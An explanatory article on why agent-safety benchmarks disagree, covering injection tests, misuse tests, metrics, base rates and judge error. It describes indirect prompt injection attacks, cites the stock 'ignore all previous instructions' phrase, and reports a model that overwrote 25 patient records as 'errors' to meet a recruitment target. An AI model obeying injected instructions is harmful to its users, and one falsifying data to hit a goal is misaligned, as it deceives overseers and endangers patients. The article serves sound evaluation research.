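# Validity of machine-learning security evaluations, and why agent-safety benchmarks rank models differently

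## What security evaluations and agent-safety benchmarks measure

A security evaluation of a machine-learning system tests how the system holds up when somebody tries to defeat, deceive or misuse it. Agent-safety benchmarks are a recent branch of this work. Each is a published collection of test cases for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, a browser or a terminal. Each benchmark produces a score that people use to compare models. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, counted 40 of these benchmarks, all published between April 2023 and March 2026.

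A developer who needs a model for an agent may compare the candidates on one such score. This makes sense only if other safety benchmarks would rank them in much the same order. Two 2026 studies, one by Li and colleagues and the other *Safety, or Just Capability?* by Wang, Han and colleagues, found that different benchmarks rank models differently. The differences arise in the steps that lead from a model to its score.

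### Three uses of machine learning in security research

In the oldest of the three uses, the learned system is a detector. It labels network traffic, program files or messages as attacks or as harmless. The evaluator tests it on items whose correct labels are known and counts how many it labels correctly and incorrectly.

A learned system can also be the target of an attack. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The evaluator carries out these attacks and counts how often they work.

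Agents cause harm through their actions. A filter can stop a harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but Li and colleagues (2026) point out that no filter can stop an email that has already been sent or a payment that has cleared. The harm may involve an attacker, or it may result only from a badly chosen goal and a careless agent.

A company might put a learned detector in front of its agent to protect it from attacks. The detector's accuracy and the rate at which attacks on the protected agent succeed are separate measurements, and a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

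### One evaluation from start to finish

The AgentDojo benchmark (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the usual steps of a security evaluation. It begins with a threat model, meaning stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The user is honest. The attacker is a third party who controls some of the text that the agent's tools return, such as an email in the user's inbox, and who wants the agent to leak data or take some other action for the attacker's benefit. Hiding instructions in data that an agent reads is called indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives both instructions and data as text and has no formal way to tell them apart. The attacker's knowledge can vary, and some attacks use the user's name or the model's name.

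The data consist of four simulated environments: an office workspace, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. They contain 27 attacker goals and 97 user tasks, such as counting and summarising the appointments on a given day. Pairing tasks with goals within each environment gives 629 security cases.

During a run, the benchmark's software, called the harness, plants the attacker's text in the environment and gives the model the user's request and a list of tools. It then executes each tool call and returns the result until the agent stops. Some agents also have a scaffold, a program around the model that plans, splits or delegates its work, so their scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model.

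A scorer then turns the recorded run into a result. In AgentDojo the scorer is ordinary code. One function checks the agent's answer and the changes in the environment to decide whether the agent solved the user's task, and another checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Many other benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that reads the run and grades it. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided one because an injection strong enough to hijack the agent might also hijack the judge.

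Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the system completes correctly. AgentDojo measures it in two ways. Benign utility is the share of the 97 tasks solved with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, so a lower ASR is safer. An evaluator can also run several attacks on each case and count a success if any of them works. The resulting ASR is at least as high as that of the best single attack.

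How models rank depends on which of these numbers is used to sort them. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weak models often failed to complete the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions. Overall ASR also depends on the mix of cases, because it averages over cases that can differ widely. Against GPT-4o, attacks in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, while one goal in the travel environment, to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details, never succeeded.

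### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Attack success needs only a tally of attempts and successes. A detector can go wrong in two directions, and for that evaluators use a confusion matrix, which crosses the true answer with the answer given. Suppose that a detector labels 100 agent runs, of which 20 are in fact unsafe:

| | Detector answers "unsafe" | Detector answers "safe" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
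| Truly unsafe | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Truly safe | 10 | 70 | 80 |

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct (15 of 25, or 0.60). *Recall* is the share of unsafe runs that the detector flags (15 of 20, or 0.75). *Specificity* is the share of safe runs that it does not flag (70 of 80, or 0.875). *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of recall and specificity (0.81). *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.67 here.

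Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 0.85 for this detector. That is only 0.05 higher than the 0.80 a program would score by answering "safe" every time. Such a program is called a constant baseline, and it cannot tell safe items from unsafe ones.

A program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe items, π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π), as Wang and colleagues explain. This is 0.33 when 20% of the items are unsafe and 0.67 when 50% are. The working detector above also had an F1 of 0.67 on its easier-to-fail mix. An F1 therefore means little without the share of unsafe items. Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for any program that always gives the same answer, whatever the mix.

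### Five benchmarks

The 2026 comparisons used five benchmarks. They differ in the model's role, who or what pushes it towards harm, and the scorer.

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) has models judge agents without acting as agents themselves. The model reads a stored record of a user's request, an agent's actions and the environment's responses, writes an analysis, and then labels the record safe or unsafe. In one example, a user leaving home asks for the electrical devices to be turned off, and the agent turns off the security cameras too. Any attacker appears only in the record, and nobody puts pressure on the model under test. Human annotators labelled the 569 records, 52.7% of them as unsafe. R-Judge ranks models by F1 and also reports recall and specificity. A separate test uses GPT-4 to grade whether the written analysis identifies the risk that the annotators described. GPT-4o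 had the highest F1 of the 11 models tested, 74%, compared with 51% for random guessing. On the records that involve attacks, it correctly labelled 92% of the unsafe ones but only 42% of the safe ones. R-Judge in effect tests models as detectors, so Li and colleagues (2026) excluded it from their 40 behavioural benchmarks.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests only the agent's next step or two after it retrieves text containing an attacker's instruction. For example, a user asks for reviews of a dentist, and one review contains an order to book an appointment. The test starts from the point where the agent has already fetched the reviews. Combining 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions gives 1,054 cases. Thirty of the attacker instructions require a single harmful tool call. The other 32 require the agent to retrieve private data and then send it to the attacker,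 and the attack succeeds only if the agent does both. The scorer extracts the tool calls from the model's output. Some outputs are too garbled to read, so InjecAgent reports two attack success rates (ASRs). ASR-all divides successes by all outputs, while ASR-valid, the headline figure, divides them by the readable ones. If a model produced 60 readable outputs in 100 and obeyed the attacker in 15, its ASR-all would be 15% and its ASR-valid 25%. GPT-4, prompted to use tools, had an ASR-valid of 24%, which rose to 47% when the injected text included a fixed sentence telling it to ignore all previous instructions. InjecAgent does not measure whether the agent completes the user's request.

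AgentDojo also tests attacks that a third party places in the data, but it demands more of the agent. The agent must decide which tools to call, sometimes in long chains, and finish the user's task despite injected text it may encounter along the way. An agent that never opens the poisoned email is never exposed to the attack. The state checks described above score both the user's goal and the attacker's, so a model that does nothing gets a perfect ASR but a utility of zero. Debenedetti and colleagues designed the benchmark so that other researchers could add tasks, defences and attacks, which makes it important to know which version and which attack produced a given score.

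In *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), the attacker is the user. The benchmark has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and variants that leave out details or add hints bring the total to 440. One task is to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. The tools are harmless imitations. Each task has a rubric, and the agent gets partial credit for each item it fulfils. In the passport task, it gets credit for calling the right tools, calling them in the right order, writing to the right address, and composing an email that requests the passport. An LLM judge decides only narrow points, such as whether the email makes that request. A second judge records refusals, and every task has a harmless counterpart that shows what the agent can do when it has no reason to refuse.

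*AgentHarm Benchmark*, a leaderboard kept by the HAL team at Princeton, ranks Meta's Llama 3.1 405B first of six models from 2024 because it has the lowest harm score, 7.5%, compared with 11.6% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Claude refused 88% of the tasks and Llama only 80%. Llama's harm score was lower because it earned only 38% of the credit on tasks it did not refuse, compared with 92% for Claude. Llama also scored lower on the harmless counterparts of the tasks, with 27% to Claude's 75%. The ranking correctly orders the models by the harm they did in these tests, but not by their willingness to do harm.

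*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) introduces ODCV-Bench, which has no attacker and instead puts agents under pressure with a performance target. In one scenario, an agent recruiting patients for a clinical trial must follow the medical criteria and invite at least 50 eligible patients a day. The database holds 55 patients, of whom 30 qualify and 25 fall just outside the limit, and the agent can edit the files. One model declared the 25 results data-entry errors and overwrote them. There are 40 such scenarios, each with one prompt that demands the result and a milder one that only makes it attractive. Four language models grade each run from 0 to 5, though no model grades its own runs, and the median is the run's final grade. The misalignment rate is the share of runs graded 3 or more, the range for intentional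 violations. Across 12 models, it ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. With zero failures in only 40 scenarios, the true rate could still be above zero, and Li and colleagues (2025) put the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data, at 8.8%.

### Validity and reliability

Whether any of the five is a valid test of safety depends on how its scores are interpreted and used. The concept of validity comes from educational and psychological testing, where *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) holds that it belongs to the meaning of the scores and the actions people base on them, not to the test itself. *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) therefore argues that evaluators should state the claim a score is meant to support, including every inference and assumption involved, and then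 check how well the evidence supports it, with more ambitious claims needing more evidence.

Claims based on a model's low ASR on InjecAgent require different amounts of evidence. Saying that the model obeyed few of these 1,054 injections requires little more than a correct count. Saying that it resists injected instructions requires a reason to think that the cases represent injections in general, including ones that attackers have not yet written. Saying that it is the safest of several candidates requires evidence about users who ask for harm, about performance targets, and about much else that InjecAgent does not contain. Li and colleagues (2025) set such limits for their own benchmark. They accept it for comparing model snapshots (exact, dated versions of a model) on the same scenarios, but not for estimating how often incidents will happen in deployment or for certifying safety.

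A test's construct is the property it should measure, such as resistance to injected instructions. Messick named two ways for a score to miss it. The first is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow, as when an "agent safety" score is based only on injection tasks. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the construct affects the score. His example is a test of subject knowledge whose difficult wording penalises poor readers. The agent-safety counterpart is capability confounding, where a model's capability affects its safety score, as with Llama's low harm score above.

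*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed using two kinds of evidence together to find out what a score reflects. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is the absence of strong agreement between measures of different traits. Both are necessary because every test combines a trait with a method, and the method also affects the score. In one set of data on schoolchildren that the paper re-examined, courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74 when classmates rated both, but classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently reflected how classmates rate one another more than they reflected courtesy.

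For agents, this means that InjecAgent and AgentDojo should agree, since both concern injected instructions, and Wang and colleagues treated that comparison as a check of convergent validity. A safety score that rose and fell with scores on a general-knowledge test would have poor discriminant validity. There is no reason to expect much agreement between AgentHarm and R-Judge, because the first tests whether an agent carries out a crime on request and the second tests whether a model recognises danger in another agent's record. Disagreement between them is not a defect in either benchmark, but it does mean that one score can't be used in place of the other.

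*Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) defines reliability as the consistency of scores across occasions of testing, editions of the test, or raters. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on one scale, where reliability is agreement between very similar measurements and validity shows in agreement between very different ones. A program that always answers "unsafe" is perfectly reliable, since it gets the same score on every repetition, but it is worthless as a judge of safety. A test cannot be valid without being reliable, because if the order of the models changes each time somebody repeats the test, no single run can justify a choice among them.

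The judge panel of ODCV-Bench shows why the distinction matters. Li and colleagues (2025) report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 for the four judge models, where 1 means perfect agreement and about 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. So the grades depend little on which judge gives them. But alpha would be just as high if all four judges missed the same kind of misconduct.

### Agreement between rankings

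Benchmarks report quantities that nobody can compare directly, such as an F1 and an ASR, so comparisons between them usually use ranks. Suppose that three tests rank four models, with 1 for the safest:

| Model | Test X | Test Y | Test Z | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

A rank correlation measures how similarly two tests order the same models. It ranges from −1 for the exact reverse order to +1 for the same order, with values around 0 meaning no relation. Spearman's version, ρ, uses the difference *d* between each model's two ranks. For *n* models without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*³ − *n*). The X and Y rankings of the four models differ only in the order of A and B, so the squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The sum is 16 for X and Z, which gives ρ = −0.6, and 18 for Y and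 Z, which gives ρ = −0.8.

Kendall's rank correlation (τ) is based on how two benchmarks order each pair of models. Four models form six pairs. X and Y put five pairs in the same order and one in opposite orders, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. X and Z put two pairs in the same order and four in opposite orders, so τ = (2 − 4)/6 = −0.33. τ and ρ nearly always have the same sign, but their sizes differ, so a τ of 0.67 does not indicate weaker agreement than a ρ of 0.8 computed from the same two columns. Before computing either coefficient, one has to make all scores run in the same direction, for instance by replacing an ASR with 1 − ASR. Otherwise perfect agreement will appear as −1.

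Kendall's W measures agreement among three or more tests on a scale from 0 to 1. If the tests agreed completely, the rank sums in the last column would be 3, 6, 9 and 12, the widest possible spread. If the disagreements cancelled out, all four sums would be 7.5. W is the total squared distance of the actual sums from 7.5, divided by the largest possible total. Here that is 9/45, or 0.2. A W of 0 means only that the disagreements cancel out. Three tests cannot all rank the models in opposite orders, because reversing an order twice restores it. Unrelated rankings have an average W of one divided by the number of tests, which is 0.33 for three tests and 0.25 for four, so a W of 0 is below the average expected by chance.

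A strong correlation across a few models can also arise by chance. Four models can be ranked in 24 different orders, and four of those orders have a ρ of 0.8 or more with any given ranking. Two unrelated tests would therefore agree at least as well as X and Y one time in six. This probability of seeing agreement at least this strong when there is no real relation is the p-value. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if its p-value is below 0.05, which with four models requires the two rankings to match exactly.

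## How a ranking can change when no model has changed

Two benchmarks can rank the same models differently because they test different properties, one gives models credit for failing through incompetence, they use different scoring formulas, or chance or a data-handling mistake affects the results. Simple arithmetic can show how each cause works.

### Different constructs

Suppose one model carries out 10% of the criminal requests it receives from users and obeys 40% of the instructions that attackers hide in its data, while a second model carries out 40% of the requests and obeys 10% of the hidden instructions. A misuse test ranks the first model as safer, an injection test ranks the second as safer, and both rankings are correct. A model can do well on one test and badly on the other because a developer can train it to refuse criminal requests without training it to ignore instructions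 hidden in the text its tools return.

Even tests that involve no attacker can rank models differently. Li and colleagues (2026) sort the risks of agents into ten categories, with goal misalignment and tool misuse as separate categories. In goal misalignment, the agent follows its instructions literally but breaks a rule that everyone took for granted. In tool misuse, the agent has a sound plan but makes a mistake carrying it out, such as paying the wrong account. An agent could therefore do well on a test of goal misalignment and badly on a test of tool misuse.

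Two injection tests can also differ in what they count as a success. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. AgentDojo counts the action alone. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message met the conditions in about 53% of those, so its attack success rate was 8.5%.

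The second condition, that the attack must stay hidden, can change the order of the models. Suppose model C takes the harmful action in 4% of attempts and hides it half the time, while model D takes it in 5% and hides it 30% of the time. C ranks as safer if every harmful action counts, but D ranks as safer if only hidden ones count, because D then scores 1.5% and C scores 2%.

### Capability confounding

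An agent completes a harmful task only if it tries to and is able to:

harmful completion = chance of attempting × chance of succeeding in an attempt

Suppose that model A attempts 60% of harmful tasks and succeeds in 30% of its attempts, so it completes 18% of the tasks. Model B attempts only 25% but succeeds in 90% of its attempts, so it completes 22.5%. Judged by completed tasks, A looks safer, although it attempts more than twice as many. The order reverses if A succeeds in more than 37.5% of its attempts. If A's success rate matched B's, A would complete 54% of the tasks without attempting any more of them.

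In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) measured attempts and successes separately for agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They planted injections in copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. In the main test, each agent started on the page with the injection, so it could not miss the attack by getting lost. Scripts checked whether the attack had succeeded, and an LLM judge decided whether the agent had attempted it. The computer-use version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the attacker's task more often than that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 74% of cases against 64%, but it was less competent and had a lower ASR, 31% against 43%.

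The choice of scorer can decide whether failed attempts count. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) planted injections in the files and command output that an agent encounters while working in a terminal, and scored every run twice. An LLM judge counted an attack as successful if the injection influenced what the agent did, while a program checked for concrete traces such as stolen files or altered credentials. Meta's small Llama-3.2-3B had a higher ASR than OpenAI's GPT-5 under the judge (29.9% against 26.3%) but a lower one under the program (16.2% against 25.8%).

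The Llama model's incompetence is a likely reason, since it completed the user's own task in only 14% of the attacked runs, compared with 94% for GPT-5. Errors by the judge may also have contributed, since its agreement with human graders was only 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

#### The Safetywashing analysis and later results

In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues tested in *Safetywashing* how closely safety benchmarks in general follow capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, using the weighted combination of 12 capability benchmarks that captured the most variation between the models, about 71%. They then reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and computed each safety benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score.

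| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (three kinds of attack) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 |

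For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability or the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore raise many safety scores just by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

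A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure something besides capability. Developers who can afford large models may also do more safety training, which would make both scores rise together. Ren and colleagues point out that a low correlation is little evidence of a benchmark's quality. The correlations for weapons knowledge are strongly negative by design, because that score falls when a model answers more questions correctly.

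They recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and both of the 2026 injection studies above did so. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between ASR and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). Nguyen and colleagues found −0.28 with MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test. More capable models were slightly harder to attack in both studies, but the relation was weak. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA Diamond, yet their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

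A weak correlation across a whole panel does not rule out capability confounding between two particular models. Capability can make an agent better at both finishing the attacker's task and noticing the attack, and the two effects can cancel. Liao and colleagues ran 50 of their cases from the start of the user's task, so agents had to find their own way to the page with the injection. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6 both had an ASR of 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to reach the right page in 15 cases, ignored the injection in 3, and tried but failed to finish the attacker's task in 7. Opus 4.6 recognised the injection as an attack in 25 cases and completed the attacker's task in the other 25. Claude Opus 4.5, which is between the two in capability, was able to finish nearly everything but recognised only 3 of the attacks, and its ASR was 83%.

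### Metric choice

The F1 of a program that always answers "unsafe" follows from the counts. F1 can be written as 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of unsafe items that the program flags, FP the number of safe items that it flags, and FN the number of unsafe items that it misses. If the share of unsafe items is π and there are *N* items in all, the program has TP = π*N*, FP = (1 − π)*N* and FN = 0. So

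F1 = 2π ÷ (2π + 1 − π) = 2π ÷ (1 + π).

Safe items that a detector correctly leaves alone appear nowhere in the formula, so F1 gives no direct credit for them. Suppose that a careful detector finds half of the unsafe items and wrongly flags only 4% of the safe ones:

| | F1, 50% unsafe | F1, 20% unsafe | Balanced accuracy, any mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Careful detector | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

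F1 ranks the constant program above the careful detector when half the items are unsafe, and below it when 20% are. The order flips when the unsafe share is about 48%. On R-Judge, where 52.7% of the items are unsafe, the constant program would score 0.69, higher than some of the models that Wang and colleagues tested.

Ren and colleagues found a similar effect in two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models answering the same questions, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score and 0.20 with root-mean-square calibration error. The Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term, which is *p*(1 − *p*) when the model is right with probability *p*. Suppose one model always claims 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always claims 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are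 perfectly calibrated, so the gap between their Brier scores, 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better), comes entirely from accuracy.

An attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a published comparison of two jailbreak methods with ASRs of 0.89 and 0.31. The method with the higher ASR had 392 responses to choose from for each harmful request, and the other had one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, since 1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98. The two ASRs measured different things, so the comparison could not show which method was better.

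The number of tries allowed per request can also change the ranking. Suppose that model E always complies with 20% of harmful requests and never with the rest, while model F has a 5% chance of complying with any harmful request on each try. With one try per request, the expected attack success rates are 20% for E and 5% for F. With 50 independent tries, where one success is enough, E stays at 20% and F rises to 92%.

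Chouldechova and colleagues observed this mechanism when they sampled responses from two Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings. With one try, the attack success rate stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings. With 49 tries, it rose as the settings became more random, because many requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working on each try.

### Base rates

Suppose that a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events, and that one event in 1,000 is an attack. Among 100,000 events there are 100 attacks, of which it catches 99, and 99,900 harmless events, of which it flags 999. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are real, so its precision is 9%. People who hear "99% recall" and conclude that an alarm is 99% likely to be real commit the base-rate fallacy. They ignore how rare attacks are. With recall *r*, false-alarm rate *f* and a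 share π of attacks,

precision = *r*π ÷ (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)).

On a test set that is half attacks, the same detector has a precision of 99%. Such a test set can also rank detectors in the wrong order for real use. Suppose a second detector catches only 80% of attacks but raises a false alarm on just 0.1% of harmless events. On the half-attack test set, the first detector has the higher F1, 0.99 against 0.89. At one attack per 1,000 events, the second has the higher F1, 0.57 against 0.17, because 44% of its alarms are real.

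The same arithmetic applies to an LLM judge that decides whether attacks on an agent succeeded. If the true ASR is α, Chouldechova and colleagues show that on average

measured ASR = *r*α + *f*(1 − α),

where *r* is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true ASR of 0.5 and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs of each, yet the measured ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. Rates of *r* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 for the first system and *r* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30 for the second would produce exactly these figures. Equal accuracy on both systems is therefore no guarantee of a fair comparison. An evaluator who knows the two rates for each system can undo the error, because α = (measured ASR − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*).

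False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they now are for the best-defended models in some tests. Suppose the judge recognises 95% of real successes. One model has a true ASR of 2%, and the judge wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks on it as successes. Another has a true ASR of 1% but an unusual style of answering, and the judge wrongly counts 4% of failed attacks on it as successes. The measured ASRs are 2.9% and 4.9%, so the safer model ranks second. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a real case in which judges often mistook a harmless behaviour peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a successful jailbreak.

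### Noise, ties and small panels

Random error in the scores makes two tests look less related than they are. The classical formula for this attenuation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other).

Suppose that the true correlation is 0.8 and each test has a reliability of 0.7. The observed correlation will be about 0.56. (The formula is exact for correlations between scores and only approximate for rank correlations.)

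Reliability in this formula is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between the models, so it depends on which models are tested. An ASR of 10% measured on 100 independent cases has a standard error of 3 percentage points. If the true ASRs of a varied set of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, reliability is 100 ÷ (100 + 9), or 0.92. If a developer tests only close rivals, whose true ASRs have a standard deviation of 3 points, reliability falls to 9 ÷ (9 + 9), or 0.5. So a benchmark that is good at separating strong models from weak ones may not help much in choosing between the best two.

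Wang and colleagues estimated reliability by randomly splitting each test's items in half and comparing the two halves. Every test with many items reached at least 0.96. With two tests that reliable, a true correlation of 0.8 would fall only to 0.77, so the choice of items can't explain a correlation near zero. A test built on two fictional scenarios, blackmail and leaking, reached only 0.70. Comparing halves doesn't show how much a model's behavior can change when somebody runs the whole test again.

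Ties also remove information from a ranking. When Wang and colleagues tried a single jailbreak prompt on 22 models, 11 refused every request, so the test could not order any of the 55 pairs among them, out of 231 pairs in total. Averaging over three jailbreak prompts left no model with a perfect score. Liao and colleagues tested seven agents against attacks that try to steal files through the file-sharing site. All seven had an ASR of zero, although they attempted the theft in 20% to 73% of cases, depending on the agent. Because these ASRs are identical, their rank correlation with other scores cannot be computed.

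Partial ties are harder to notice. A ceiling that causes them can hide a disagreement between two tests as well as create the appearance of one. Suppose that test X ranks six models from 1 to 6, and that test Y agrees about the last three but gives the first three a perfect score. The tied models each get the average rank of 2, and ρ is 0.94. If a harder version of test Y separated the first three and ranked them in the opposite order to test X, ρ would be 0.77.

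When only a few models are tested, chance alone can produce a large correlation between two tests. If the tests are unrelated, the standard error of Spearman's ρ is 1 ÷ √(*n* − 1), which is 0.41 for 7 models and 0.24 for 18. Values beyond ±0.5 are unsurprising with 7 models and rare with 18. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.02 between two tests across 18 models. When they drew random sets of 7 from those models, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

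A small panel of models can also miss a real correlation. The same authors estimate that a study of 18 models has an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation only if it is at least about 0.62. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 with 13 models, which is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.74 to 0.29.

### Reversed scores and missing outputs

Readers, like programmers, can overlook whether a higher score means a safer model or a less safe one. Ren and colleagues report a correlation of −0.31 between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks, which means that more capable models tended to be less safe. Dziemian and colleagues also report −0.31, but between capability and attack success rate, which means that more capable models tended to be safer.

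When three or more tests are compared, a reversed column can lower Kendall's W but cannot make it negative, so the error is easier to miss. Suppose that three tests rank four models identically, so that W is 1. If somebody reverses one column by mistake, the rank sums become 6, 7, 8 and 9, and W drops to 0.11. Score direction is therefore worth checking whenever W is very low, as with the 0.10 that Li and colleagues (2026) found for four benchmarks.

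Evaluators must choose how to score unreadable outputs, even if they don't notice doing so, and the choice can change the ranking. Wang and colleagues gave models 300 InjecAgent cases, and Llama-3.1-8B produced readable output in only 116. Its score for resisting injections was 32% with unreadable outputs ignored, 12% with them counted as successful attacks, and 74% with them counted as safe. Amazon's Nova Pro had 275 readable outputs, and its score only moved between 55% and 64%. Llama was therefore far behind Nova Pro under the first two rules and ten points ahead under the third. More capable models tended to produce more readable outputs (ρ = 0.55), so the scoring rule can bring capability confounding back into a safety score.

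Unfinished runs can have the same effect. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ASR of 3.2% according to the LLM judge, the lowest of 19 models. But a spending limit had cut the model's runs short, and the researchers warn against reading the figure as robustness. According to the program that looked for concrete traces, its ASR was 11.4%, and six models had lower ASRs.

The number of attacked runs in the same study also varied, from 94 for one model to 1,977 for another. Unequal coverage is harmless if the missing cases resemble the rest, but it can reverse a ranking if they don't. Suppose attacks through files succeed 40% of the time against model G and 50% against model H, while attacks through emails succeed 10% of the time against G and 20% against H. If G faces 90 file attacks and 10 email attacks, and H faces 10 and 90, their overall ASRs are 37% and 23%, so H looks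 safer even though it is more vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

### Faults and legitimate differences

Disagreement between tests of different constructs is legitimate, and no correction should remove it.

Reversed columns and unstated rules for missing outputs are faults that anyone with the original records can fix without running a model again. A judge that errs more on one model than on another is also a fault, but fixing it requires a sample of runs graded by hand. Runs that a spending limit cut short have to be repeated.

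Whether other differences are faults depends on what the score is used to claim. If a model has a low ASR because it is incompetent, the score misleads only when somebody reads it as unwillingness to do harm or expects it to stay low after an upgrade. An evaluator can reasonably allow one try or 50, and make half of the test cases attacks or one in 1,000, if those choices match the situation of interest. It is a mistake to compare scores that rest on different choices, or to use a score from one situation to pick a model for another. F1 is a poor basis for any claim that a model can tell safe from unsafe, because a program that cannot do so may outrank one that can.

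Noise limits what a test can show, and evaluators can reduce it with more cases, repeated runs and larger panels. They are at fault, however, if they present a difference in rank well within the margin of error as a difference between models.

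## Surveys of published papers: which errors are common

Several groups of researchers have counted how often errors like these occur in published security research. They list known errors, which they call pitfalls, then check a set of papers for each one. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring et al., 2022) covers research on systems that use machine learning to solve security problems, such as malware detectors. A shorter version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024), has the same pitfalls and figures. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) covers security research on large language models. Daniel Arp, Erwin Quiring and Christian Wressnegger worked on both the 2022 and 2025 surveys, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first.

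### Ten pitfalls in learning-based security

The ten pitfalls of Arp and colleagues follow the order of the work, from collecting data to putting the system into use.

*Sampling bias* means that the data do not represent the conditions in which the system will be used. Few public sources of Android apps exist, so researchers often combine several, and may end up with harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app markets. *Label inaccuracy* means that the labels treated as correct are wrong or unstable. Many researchers label programs as malicious or harmless using antivirus verdicts from the VirusTotal service, which can be inconsistent and can change over time. Removing the doubtful programs from the test set does not solve the problem, because the detector will have to classify such programs in real use.

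*Data snooping* means that a system learns from information it would not have in practice. It takes three forms:

- In test snooping, the test items influence the system before the final evaluation. A researcher might, for instance, compute word weights over the whole dataset and only then split it into training and test sets.
- In temporal snooping, the researcher ignores dates, so a detector may train on this year's malware and then "predict" last year's.
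- In selective snooping, the researcher cleans the data using knowledge that nobody has in the field, for example by dropping every app that too few antivirus products flag.

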